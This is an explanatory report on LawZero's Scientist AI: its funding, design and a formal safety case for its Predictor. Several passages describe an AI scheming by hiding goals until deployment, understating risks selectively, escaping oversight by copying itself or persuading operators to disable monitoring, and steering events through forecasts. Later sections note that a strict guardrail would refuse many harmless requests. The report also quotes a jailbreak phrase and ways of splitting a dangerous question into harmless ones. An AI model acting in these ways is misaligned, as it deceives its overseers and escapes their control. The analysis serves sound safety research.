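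Some of the founding donors have ties to Anthropic, whose models LawZero might one day have to judge. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. An investor in Anthropic could lose money if LawZero persuaded governments that goal-seeking models were too dangerous to sell, though these donors might simply have backed two approaches to the same danger. NVIDIA has a similar conflict of interest, because a slower AI race would probably reduce its chip sales.

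Bengio's letter of October 2026 is the best evidence that these donors have not silenced LawZero. Less than three months after NVIDIA's gift, he publicly asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most advanced AI, which include Anthropic and many of NVIDIA's biggest customers. Someone anxious to keep donors happy would not have published it. But Bengio is famous enough to say what he likes, and donors can more easily influence which projects an organisation starts than what he says. If LawZero dropped a study because it feared a donor would not renew its funding, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

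Government influence is a more serious worry because the sums are much larger. If both governments paid in full, they would have supplied about 86% of all the money LawZero had raised, in equal shares. If Germany dropped out, Canada alone would have supplied about 75%. Before September, LawZero could probably have survived losing any one of several donors. Canada's funding will be much harder to replace once LawZero has hired a few hundred people and committed to a data centre.

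The Canadian government also wants benefits from LawZero that have little to do with whether Scientist AI is safe. Solomon said the investment would strengthen Canada's sovereign AI capacity and help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". The 360 jobs and the computers in Canada are part of this. The government also values prestige, and in *Canada is leading by example in AI* (2026), Riehl credited Canada with retaking a leading role in developing the technology during the week of the announcement.

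These aims mostly affect where LawZero works and whom it hires, and they might not affect the science. A result that embarrassed the government would be harder to handle. Suppose LawZero used its benchmarks to compare language models and found that Cohere's were unusually deceptive. Ottawa promotes Cohere as a national champion, and LawZero hopes to work with it. LawZero would have a financial reason to delay publication or soften the wording, even if no official asked it to. There is no sign that anything like this has happened.

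LawZero's main reply has been that it is a nonprofit, but it still has to please its funders. On the day of the announcement, Riehl quoted LawZero's old claim that it was insulated from government pressures, which LawZero had already dropped from its own description. The independent majority on its board offers somewhat better protection, provided the directors are willing to turn down money.

Public funding also has a good record in this field. Canadian research money supported Bengio's work on neural networks in the 2000s, when few companies were interested, and he was free to publish his findings, as academic grants usually allow. The Canadian and German investment may come with stricter terms because ministers justify it by national sovereignty. Those terms may especially restrict who owns inventions and whether LawZero may share them abroad. If the final agreements let LawZero publish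 safety results without government approval and license its methods to foreign developers, there will be much less reason to worry that the funding will steer its work.

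## The planned system and how its parts work

LawZero has described the design of Scientist AI in three main documents: the February 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues, the white paper by Fornasiere and colleagues, dated March 2026, and the July 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In all three, one part of the system proposes explanations and another estimates probabilities. The biggest change is that the first part no longer has to be trustworthy. LawZero has also given a larger role to the ordinary code around these parts, which now determines whether the system releases an answer and may one day run an agent.

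### How the design changed

In the 2025 plan, a world model would take in observations and generate theories about what causes what. Each theory's weight would depend on how well it explained the data and how short it was. Each extra bit in a theory's description would halve its starting weight, so ten would cut it by a factor of 1,024. An inference machine would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives an action a 40% chance of doing harm while the other gives it none. The answer would be 20%. Bengio and colleagues worried that an ordinary neural network might settle on one of the two theories and be overconfident.

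The world model would also supply training data. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can practise on as many computer-generated games as the available computing power allows. In the same way, the world model would generate imaginary cases for the inference machine, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. But errors in the world model could spread into whatever the inference machine learned from it. Researchers had also so far tried the methods for sampling theories only in narrow fields, on theories short enough for a small network to write.

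Fornasiere and colleagues changed the design so that the part that must be trusted is a neutral estimator. A generator writes hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator judges how likely they are to be true. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the system doesn't rely on them until the estimator has rated them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a court that independently weighs the charges the police bring. They still want a full causal world model, but as a later goal.

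The July paper keeps this division but renames the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor. It also adds the Scaffold, the code that queries the Predictor and controls what the system outputs.

| Job | February 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose explanations | World model | Generator | Explainer |
| Estimate probabilities | Inference machine | Estimator | Predictor |
| Check for harm | Another copy of Scientist AI | Another copy of Scientist AI | The Predictor, used as a guardrail |
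| Control what leaves the system | Guardrail threshold | Limits on what users may ask | Scaffold |

Several features have stayed the same. Each well-posed question has one correct probability, which follows from the data and the starting assumptions, and training pushes the system toward it. The part that estimates probabilities keeps no memory from one question to the next. LawZero still plans to train the full system from scratch, because a network that began as a language model might retain human goals it had learned to imitate. The 2025 plan included a quicker option of adapting an existing language model into a guardrail. The July paper allows for experiments that start from a language model, but only as evidence about the method.

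In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said his approach "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". The host, Rob Wiblin, took this to mean that developers could keep almost all their current techniques and data. That may be true of the techniques, but a company would have to rewrite its training data. It also could not convert a finished model into a Predictor, so it would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

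### Sorting facts from claims

The pipeline begins with raw material such as web pages, scientific papers and code. Contextualization turns each record into either a factual statement or a communication act. The July paper defines a factual record as one that contains a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, with a note of who said it, where and when.

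One of the paper's examples comes from the Flat Earth Society:

- **Before:** "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."
- **After:** In its 2025 FAQ, the Flat Earth Society stated: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."

The rewritten sentence is true even though the original is false, so a system can learn from it without learning a falsehood. The method also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because it is either true or false that Bengio said "Hello!" on a given occasion.

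Whenever a training record contains a claim, LawZero also enters the claim on its own as a hypothesis, written in the same form as a fact but with its truth unknown (a latent variable, in statistical terms). Without this rule, the system would only learn who says what. The Predictor has to estimate how likely the hypothesis is, given everything else in the data. The truth of a claim is one possible reason why somebody made it, and the speaker's intentions are another.

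A made-up example shows why the source matters. Suppose a claim about a new drug has a 50% chance of being true. A careful reviewer would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so an endorsement from the reviewer raises the probability to 89%. A salesman would endorse it 80% of the time either way, so his endorsement leaves the probability at 50%, however often he repeats it.

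Fornasiere and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an imagined internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would begin to repeat the claim, but Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make it. However, a forger who produced hundreds of reports that looked careful and independent could still shift its estimate of whether a claim is true, and LawZero claims only partial resistance to such poisoning.

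LawZero proposes to label few statements as facts and to treat most sources as communication acts. But its examples of facts are looser than its definition. *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero's short introduction to the July paper, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and the paper also counts the Earth's orbit around the Sun as a fact. Neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a theorem. Elsewhere, the paper treats published scientific theories as communication acts but lets the pipeline's designers give some scientific statements factual status.

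So the designers decide, at least in borderline cases, which statements the training data presents as observed. This hardly matters for smoking, but it would matter for a disputed finding in nutrition or economics, because the Predictor would treat such statements as true. Even measurements can be wrong if a thermometer is faulty or a laboratory invents its readings. LawZero proposes data-quality checks and more cautious answers where such errors are likely. It does not promise that the system will find the truth about contested moral questions.

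The training set is also too large for people to label by hand, so LawZero plans to automate the work. It has published requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. A language model would be an obvious tool, but its mistakes in telling fact from opinion would become part of the Predictor's evidence.

### From a statement to a probability

The Predictor, which LawZero writes as Q, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The input can also include context, such as medical test results. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and Q returns 0.05.

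A language model also calculates probabilities, but for how likely each possible next word is in a text. After the words "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 85% and "Sydney" 8%, because people sometimes write the wrong city. Q would instead receive the complete statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and should return a probability close to zero.

A language model's probabilities must also add up to 100% across all the possible next words, so "rain", "drizzle" and "showers" each take a share even when they describe the same weather. Q rates each statement separately, so it can give 90% both to snow and to freezing temperatures on the same day. Bengio and colleagues describe this as estimating the probabilities of events instead of the probabilities of their descriptions. If a user asks a chatbot for the chance of rain, the figure it writes is text, shaped by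 the same training as the rest of its answers.

Q could still do a language model's job indirectly. Somebody could ask it how likely the next word of a text is to be "Sydney", then ask the same about every other word. LawZero uses this construction to argue that contextualization loses no information. It also means a good Predictor must be able to predict human writing very well, including lies and manipulation.

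Depending on the form of the question, Q either gives its own estimate of whether something is true or predicts what somebody would say. Bengio discussed this distinction in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned. According to the talk's summary, a system that keeps the two kinds of question separate may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

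Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask questions only in "fact mode", the form reserved for facts, and would forbid questions about how agents behave. Otherwise, a user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug and get instructions in the form of a prediction. These limits could not apply inside the system, because a guardrail has to predict what people and AI agents will do.

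### Reasons and approximations

No computer could calculate the ideal probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues explain why with the example of wet grass. It is fairly easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it has rained. It is harder to estimate how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, because snow, sleet or a sprinkler could also explain it, and each of these depends on other unstated facts. Just 30 unknown yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations.

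LawZero plans to approximate the answer in two ways. The quick way uses a neural network that does most of the computation during training and then answers immediately. In the slower way, the Explainer proposes a few statements relevant to the question. Q then rates each statement, estimates the answer under each possibility, and averages the results.

Take a mathematical conjecture to which Q gives 60% at first sight. The Explainer proposes a sketch of a proof. Q gives the sketch a 90% chance of being valid, in which case the conjecture is certainly true. If the sketch is not valid, Q gives the conjecture 40%. These made-up numbers produce a new estimate of

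$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.94$$

This calculation follows the law of total probability, which also gives researchers a way to check the system. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a paper by researchers outside LawZero, describes the requirement that a well-trained Predictor give the same answer whether it estimates a probability directly or calculates it this way. In the example, Q's first estimate of 60% was therefore inconsistent with its other estimates, and training should reduce such gaps. If they remain, the system's answers depend on how someone breaks up the question.

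The user can also read the Explainer's statements as a record of the reasoning, with a probability for each. During training, the Explainer proposes hypotheses for Q to rate, so Q can learn about things that nobody observed directly, such as whether a reported claim is true.

LawZero's argument that the Explainer need not be trusted is sound if Q's probabilities are exact, because the average is then the same whichever statements the Explainer chooses. If the probabilities are approximate, the choice can change the average. An Explainer that regularly left out signs of danger could then lower the estimated risk without making any false statements. Training should penalise the resulting inconsistencies, but only those it detects.

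Bengio and colleagues acknowledge how much an approximation can miss. They compare the search for good theories to a visually impaired climber's attempt to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The climber can guess from experience where more mountains might be, but can never be sure of having found them all. The researchers suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories at the start, so that it at least considers those.

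Smaller errors are easier to allow for. If tests showed that Q's estimates were usually within 2 percentage points of the right answer, a rule meant to block actions above 5% would have to start blocking at 3%. LawZero wants such margins for safety-critical decisions, and wants the system to give no answer when it is very uncertain. In daily use, a system this cautious would refuse many harmless requests.

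### Releasing or withholding an answer

For each request, the Scaffold queries Q for the probability that the user's statement is true. Before releasing the number, it uses Q to estimate the chance of harm if the user receives it and the chance of harm if the user gets no answer. If releasing the number would add too much risk, the Scaffold returns a "no prediction" symbol instead.

In LawZero's example, the user asks whether a series of steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that they would. The estimated chance of harm if the user receives this answer is 30%. LawZero gives no figure for the chance of harm without an answer. If it were 1%, answering would add 29 percentage points of risk.

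The July paper measures the added risk in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Here the increase is

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.75$$

which means that the answer would make the odds of harm about 42 times higher. If the designers had set the threshold at 0.69, the point at which the odds double, the system would abstain.

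This choice of scale makes the rule strict about rare disasters and rather lenient where the danger is already high. Raising a risk from 0.01% to 0.1% multiplies the odds by ten, so the threshold would block the answer even though the risk remains small. The same threshold would allow an answer that raises a risk from 50% to 60%, because the odds grow by a factor of only 1.5. A designer worried about the lenient cases could add a separate limit on the total risk.

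LawZero calls the combination of Q and this rule the guardrailed Predictor. In its introductory article, the guardrailed Predictor makes the two harm estimates, while in the July paper Q makes them and the guardrailed Predictor is the resulting system. In both versions, the same model answers the question and estimates the danger of answering it, so a gap in the model's knowledge of chemistry could affect both the answer and the harm estimates.

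LawZero expects common tricks for getting around safety rules to work less well on this system, but says this needs more study. If a user writes "ignore all previous instructions", the system records only that somebody wrote those words. A user might also split a dangerous question into many harmless ones. The Scaffold can pass Q a history of earlier questions to guard against this, although the history is optional in the July paper.

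A refusal can reveal information. If the toxin recipe had no chance of working, telling the user so might add little risk, and the system might answer. A user who tried many recipes could then take each refusal as a sign that the recipe was promising. The Scaffold could avoid this by refusing every question on the subject, but it would then also turn away legitimate researchers.

The system's designers also have to decide what counts as harm, which they do by describing the harmful event in ordinary language. They set a risk threshold for each answer and a limit on the risk from the whole deployment. The July paper does not settle what the right description would be, and acknowledges that a description that could withstand a determined optimiser would arguably already solve the alignment problem. LawZero argues that the description can be imperfect because the Predictor never learns to pursue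 it. Only the guardrail uses it, to decide what to block.

To guard against vague wording, the system in the 2025 plan would consider several plausible readings of a safety rule and estimate the chance that an action violates at least one of them. If a rule forbids "serious injury", for example, a guardrail could consider some readings that include psychological harm and some that don't. The July paper keeps the idea of weighing several readings.

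The rule also relies on the assumption that silence is the safe choice. That is reasonable when someone asks for a toxin recipe, but not when a hospital needs a warning about a failing ventilator. LawZero accepts that such cases need a different threshold and, when the system controls actions, a safe default other than doing nothing.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing an answer can affect whether it is accurate. Suppose the system publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail. Depositors stay calm, and 5% is the right figure. If it publishes 80% instead, they rush to withdraw their money, and 80% is the right figure. Both forecasts are honest in the sense that they remain correct after publication.

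The 2025 plan dealt with the influence of the system's own answers by asking about an imaginary world in which they had none. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, lists the idea that an AI "can't model itself but can still predict the world" among Bengio's philosophically difficult claims. The July design partly meets this objection. Q now learns to predict what would happen if the Scaffold released a particular number, and the Scaffold looks for a number that would still be right after its release.

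When several numbers pass this test, the system needs a way to choose among them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast about the future. The July paper also allows the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm. In the bank example, most people would want the 5% forecast, but a system that picks it to keep the bank open is using its forecast to influence events. LawZero defends this preference on the grounds that it is written in code people can read and audit, and that training still doesn't reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

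### Building agents on the Predictor

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated turning Scientist AI into an agent mainly as a danger. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, use separate software to carry out the answers, and feed the results into the next question. LawZero's current research aims to make that conversion deliberately and safely. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio envisioned more capable systems built on an honest core, which people could audit and constrain. According to Wiblin, Bengio has since extended the design and believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

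The July paper outlines one arrangement, in which the Scaffold gets a proposed action from an untrusted AI agent and then queries the Predictor about how likely the action is to do harm. In a simpler arrangement with no other agent, the Scaffold could hold a goal, list possible actions, and use Q to estimate how likely each one was to achieve the goal and to cause harm. The goal and the memory of past steps would then be in readable code, and the Predictor would only answer queries.

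LawZero sets conditions for the use of tools such as databases and simulations. A tool may help Q answer the current question more accurately, but its results must enter as information, and new documents must first go through contextualization. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, LawZero wants to measure its success by better prediction, not by some effect on the world. These conditions limit how an agent could learn from experience. Developers could add records of its actions to the data for a later Predictor, but could not reward the current Predictor for actions that turned out well.

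Scientist AI could help with scientific research without becoming a full agent. In the 2025 plan, it would look for experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories, people would carry them out, and the results would go into the data for the next round. However, the planned tool for proposing experiments would favour gaining information. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals, and want to exclude experiments that would gain information by tampering with the source of that information.

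"Non-agentic" accurately describes what LawZero wants the Predictor to be. It is less accurate for the system that answers the public, because the Scaffold withholds answers to prevent harm, which is a goal in LawZero's broad sense. The term is still defensible there because the goal is narrow and visible, but it does not fit an agent built on the Predictor. The July paper acknowledges that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. LawZero could fairly describe such a product as an agent with a non-agentic core.

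Readable goals would be an improvement on goals hidden in a neural network, but they would not make an agent safe by themselves. An agent that searches through many actions is much more likely to come across a guardrail error than a person who asks one question. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes only 1 harmful action in 1,000. An agent that considered 5,000 harmful actions would find about five that passed, and if those happened to be the most effective ways to reach its goal, it would choose one of them, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

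Bengio and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They wanted the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and to use more computing time on suspicious cases. A good guardrail would also become stricter as the number of proposals grows. LawZero would have to work out how strict, because the July paper leaves the design of such agents to later work.

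## Evidence from theory: the formal safety case and its limits

LawZero has published a formal safety argument for only one part of Scientist AI, the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* separates its theorems and propositions, which follow from stated definitions and requirements, from its claims and assumptions, which rest on informal reasoning. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Its proof is only a few lines long, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

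In an October 2025 talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) presented an earlier version of the safety case in two parts. First, training should ignore any effect the system's answers have on the world, so that goal-directed Predictors gain no advantage. Second, the best possible score should belong to a Predictor without goals, which puts goal-directed ones at a disadvantage. The July 2026 paper turns the first part into a formal requirement called consequence invariance. Real training stops before it reaches the best possible score, which leaves a gap in the second part that the paper's theorem fills.

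### Forecasts that make themselves true

LawZero points out that a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup can easily forecast the result correctly by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose.

Some made-up numbers show how scoring could encourage this. Suppose Brazil would lose 40% of its matches if he played honestly. Log loss, a common way to score forecasts, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. If the player honestly forecasts a 40% chance of defeat, he averages 0.67 nats per match. If he forecasts 99% and throws every match, he averages 0.01. On old matches, whose results he cannot change, the honest forecast still averages 0.67, but the 99% forecast averages 2.77.

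Under the July paper's consequence invariance rule, no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The rule applies to the objective J (the score that training minimises), to the way training adjusts the network, and to the choice among saved versions. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of an answer, but its score must depend on whether the forecast matches the evidence, not on whether the consequence is welcome.

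Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers who considered building a question-answering AI, or oracle, expected to train it by rewarding correct predictions about the future. Such a system could earn more reward by misleading people now, if that brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict, as it would be if people had killed each other.

Developers could break the rule without touching the training code. If they released several versions and kept the one that made the fewest errors in use, they would be selecting a Predictor partly for its influence on events. The rule allows them to add what they observe after a release to the data for a later model, but not to use those observations to choose which kind of Predictor to keep. Companies ordinarily select products this way, keeping whatever satisfies customers. LawZero would have to avoid doing the same once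 it had customers.

### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

The formal definition starts from the set of all possible worlds, each of which settles the truth of every statement. A consequence shuffle, written σ, pairs each world with another that has the same past, and it leaves the starting probability of every event unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin is a simple example. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle, every context x and every statement y that it can take as input,

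$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

The objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the Predictor with its questions shuffled. The training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one Predictor to another is as likely as the same step between their shuffled versions. LawZero requires this property of the objective and the training process but not of every Predictor produced during training, because an untrained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly lack it.

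The ideal posterior, P<sub>n</sub>, gives the same answers after a shuffle because it depends only on the starting probabilities and past data, and a shuffle changes neither.

The July paper includes an example of what this prevents. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for its next step becomes correct once published. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker by choosing its forecasts. Swapping left and right is a consequence shuffle here, so an invariant Predictor that pulls the marker right at −3 must pull it left equally hard at +3. It therefore cannot drive the marker to +5 from both sides. Bengio and his co-authors admit that it could still hold the marker at zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

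Catastrophes have no such obvious mirror image. A shuffle can exchange a catastrophe for other futures with the same total probability, but those futures may have so little in common that no question of reasonable length describes them. The strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles lead to outcomes that a question can describe. The paper calls this a critical caveat but does not analyse it.

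The plain rule against rewarding consequences is more useful to an engineer than the symmetry, because the rule can be checked by reading the training code, while the symmetry is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. One way to follow the rule is to learn explanations from past data, then train forecasts to agree with them, while blocking any learning signal from travelling back from the forecasts. LawZero has not yet shown that this construction satisfies the formal definition, and the exact relationship between the rule and the symmetry is still an open question.

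### The safety theorem

The theorem needs a definition of danger. For the harmful event H that the designers have described, it compares two policies over the whole period of use: releasing whatever the guardrail lets through, and refusing every question. The risk that a Predictor adds is

$$a_H(Q) = \Big[\operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \text{deploy } \gamma_Q\big) - \operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \text{always refuse}\big)\Big]_+$$

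Here γ<sub>Q</sub> is the Predictor behind its guardrail, logit means log-odds, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. A Predictor is dangerous if a<sub>H</sub>(Q) exceeds A<sub>safe</sub>, a limit the designers set. The probabilities in this definition come from the ideal posterior, so "dangerous" means dangerous as far as a perfect reasoner could tell from the training data.

The next step sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their value of J, so that each band contains Predictors of similar overall accuracy. Two numbers then describe how common the dangerous ones are:

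- **R<sub>shell</sub>** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- **C<sub>bad</sub>** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

Write ν<sub>t</sub> for the distribution of Predictors after t steps of training. The theorem is

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

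The proof has four steps:

1. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is a sum over the bands. Each term is the chance that training lands in the band times the dangerous fraction there.
2. That fraction is at most C<sub>bad</sub> times the fraction before training.
3. The fraction before training is at most R<sub>shell</sub>.
4. The chances of landing in the various bands add up to 1, which leaves C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

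If one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training can multiply that share by up to 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which provides no protection.

LawZero's requirements include that a finite C<sub>bad</sub> exists and that training never reaches Predictors that random initialisation could not have produced. But some finite C<sub>bad</sub> always exists when the number of bands is finite, because no fraction can exceed 1. The theorem is useful only if the product is small, and the July paper concedes that nobody can directly compute either number. LawZero announced that the chance of a dangerous system was "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, which included these two numbers being small.

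### Why harm would need many coordinated errors

LawZero's case for a small R<sub>shell</sub> begins with harms such as escape from human oversight and a gradual concentration of money or political influence. A system could escape oversight by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Bengio and his co-authors argue that a single bad forecast would rarely cause either harm. The Predictor would have to understate the danger repeatedly, in answers consistent with one another, while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to stay in use.

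They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack. A search can find the needle reliably only with some signal that it is getting closer, and consequence-invariant training provides none.

Their worked example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to 100 people who were healthy when they started using it. Each person has 100 conversational turns at which the guardrail should have stepped in, so it must fail 10,000 times. If 1% of Predictors would fail at any given turn, and the failures were independent, the fraction that failed at all of them would be

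$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper presents this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. That caution is justified because one neural network produces all 10,000 answers, so its errors are likely to be related. Suppose 1% of Predictors had learned that messages in a warm, supportive tone are harmless. That one bad generalisation might make them miss every one of the chatbot's manipulative messages, an error pattern that could look coordinated from outside. The dangerous fraction would then be close to 1%.

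Some harms also need only one error, such as the guardrail wrongly releasing a working recipe for a toxin to a user. The designers could still choose such a release as their event H, and the theorem would still hold, but they would have no reason to expect R<sub>shell</sub> to be small.

### What one dishonest answer costs

Training does penalise a Predictor that understates a risk. Suppose the right probability of harm is 30% and the Predictor answers 5%. With log loss, the expected extra penalty is

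$$0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} + 0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 0.32 \text{ nats}$$

The July paper does not specify this penalty. It requires an objective that is zero only when the Predictor matches the ideal posterior on every question, calculated as a weighted average of penalties for single questions. Extra log loss and squared error (0.0625 here) both meet this requirement if every question has some weight. Plain log loss would need an adjustment, because even a perfect forecast of a 30% event has an average log loss of 0.61 nats. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the new objective is not very different from the one used in ordinary pretraining, which minimises log loss.

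If the Predictor estimated the risk of harm at 5%, the guardrail might still block the answer. In the earlier toxin example, the chance of harm without an answer was 1%, and the guardrail blocked anything that doubled the odds. Moving from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five. To get the answer through by changing only this estimate, the Predictor would have to put the risk below 2%, for a penalty of about 0.58 nats. It would incur a smaller total penalty, about 0.33 nats, by estimating the risk at 5% with the answer and 3% without it, which would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.7. Auditors should therefore check both estimates, since overstating the risk without an answer also weakens the guardrail.

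These penalties are large for a single question but barely change the average over all questions. LawZero requires safety questions to have a minimum weight in that average. Suppose they receive 1% of the total weight, and the Predictor answers dishonestly on one safety question in 10,000. At 0.32 nats each, the dishonest answers would add about 0.0000003 nats to the average. Training could therefore fail to detect a Predictor that was dishonest about a few dangers, though it would easily detect one that was dishonest about most. The safety case has to show that such selectively dishonest Predictors are rare among those with equally good scores.

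### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio compared the protection to the harmlessness of an untrained system, asking "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because R<sub>shell</sub> compares Predictors within the same band. In the band where a well-trained Predictor ends up, the relevant random networks are the extremely rare ones that happen to be just as accurate. Those networks would be highly capable, so incompetence would not make them safe.

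LawZero answers with a geometric argument. An appendix to the July paper treats each question as a separate dimension along which a Predictor can be wrong. In the simplest case, the Predictor's overall error is equally likely to point in any direction. If there are a million dimensions and 100 of them matter for a particular harm, those 100 contain, on average, one ten-thousandth of the total squared error. If they had to contain 1% to cause the harm, the appendix's formula would put the fraction of dangerous directions below 10<sup>−7,800</sup>.

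The appendix then adds corrections for less convenient cases. Within a band B, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

$$\exp\big[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\big]$$

The last term, the geometric rarity, grows with the number of dimensions d<sub>B</sub>. The other three terms reduce the protection. N<sub>H</sub>(B) counts the error patterns that would cause the harm, K<sub>B</sub><sup>μ</sup> measures how strongly random initialisation favours them, and K<sub>B</sub>(t) measures how strongly training accidentally favours them. LawZero expects the rarity term to be by far the largest.

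Some changes to a network barely affect its score. Bengio and his co-authors warn that if such changes produce harmful errors, those errors may no longer be rare. The selective Predictor described above is a worrying case because its errors barely affect its average score.

Counting each answer as a separate dimension may also exaggerate how rare dishonest Predictors are. A network calculates all its answers from shared weights, and a short rule can produce a long pattern of errors. Suppose that random networks favour simple rules, with each extra bit of description halving a rule's frequency. If an honest Predictor needed only 20 extra bits to become selectively dishonest, dishonest Predictors would be about a millionth as common as honest ones. That fraction is small but far larger than 10<sup>−7,800</sup>, and training might multiply it. In LawZero's formula this effect would appear in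 K<sub>B</sub><sup>μ</sup>, which nobody has estimated.

LawZero's count of error patterns makes scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training to pursue a hidden goal later, look rare. Researchers who worry about scheming count goals instead, and it looks common to them because many different goals could give a system a reason to answer accurately until it was in use. A Predictor with any of these goals would score as well as an honest one until its answers diverged. Neither count establishes how often real training produces such a system.

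LawZero has some further grounds for optimism. Its Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it would have to reconstruct any plan from each question alone. Readable explanations could expose a plan, and false ones would tend to create inconsistencies that training penalises. Some evidence from small networks also suggests that ordinary training resembles picking at random among networks that fit the data equally well, which would keep C<sub>bad</sub> low. But the network might contain a goal that its written explanations never express. The July paper acknowledges that it only partly solves this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

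The definition of R<sub>shell</sub> is a separate problem because it uses the worst of all the bands, including the one where untrained networks start. Suppose the guardrail's relative rule decided whether the mental-health chatbot could send a message. An untrained Predictor would estimate the risk at about 50% whether or not the message was sent. The message would appear to add no risk, so the guardrail would allow every message. Most Predictors in that band would behave the same way, so R<sub>shell</sub> would be close to 1 and the main bound would be useless for this harm.

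LawZero argues that starting near 50% makes initialisation safer, but this holds only if the guardrail blocks any action above an absolute level of risk. Nobody would deploy an untrained guardrail, and the formula for a single band avoids the problem once training has progressed. Adding an absolute limit would be a simple fix.

### How close training has to get

The theorem applies at every step and does not require near-perfect training. This is its main advantage over a simpler result that LawZero offers as a fallback. In that result, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior as computing power grows, and the deployed system becomes as safe as the ideal one. A reader who doubts that C<sub>bad</sub> is small can rely on the fallback, but then has to accept that training approaches the ideal.

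The July paper assumes this convergence without proving it. Given the assumption, it proves that confident errors become rare. For instance, the proportion of questions on which the Predictor puts a risk below 5% when the evidence supports more than 10% should shrink toward zero. This proportion is calculated over the questions that the system normally receives, so a question that almost nobody asks can still get a confident wrong answer, and someone trying to defeat the guardrail would look for such questions.

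Even an ideal Predictor might not be safe enough, because each answer could pass the guardrail while adding a little risk, and these additions could accumulate. If ten answers each came just short of doubling the odds of a disaster, and their effects compounded, the odds would rise almost 1,000-fold, taking the risk from 0.01% to about 9%. LawZero therefore has to assume that the ideal posterior, deployed behind the guardrail, stays within A<sub>safe</sub> over the whole period of use. It suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers. A system that answered millions of questions would have to allow very little added risk per answer, or reset the budget from time to time and justify doing so.

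### Whether the ideal posterior deserves trust

Contextualization affects the safety case through the ideal posterior. If the pipeline labelled a false claim as fact, the proof would still hold, but the posterior would treat that claim as certain. For example, if the data recorded as fact that a dangerous chemical was harmless, a Predictor that helped someone make it would count as safe, because the posterior that defines danger would contain the same mistake. Missing data creates a similar problem with undiscovered hazards.

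The safety case also depends on which meaning of "true" the Predictor learns. Most of its data record what people said, so it could learn to treat "X is true" as "a careful expert would say X", which gives nearly the same answers wherever experts are right. LawZero expects the Predictor to learn the real meaning because one fact about the world can explain many people's statements, along with measurements and contradictions between sources. That is plausible for chemistry, where experiments constrain the answer, but less so for a person's private intentions. The July paper treats this expectation as a premise that researchers still have to test.

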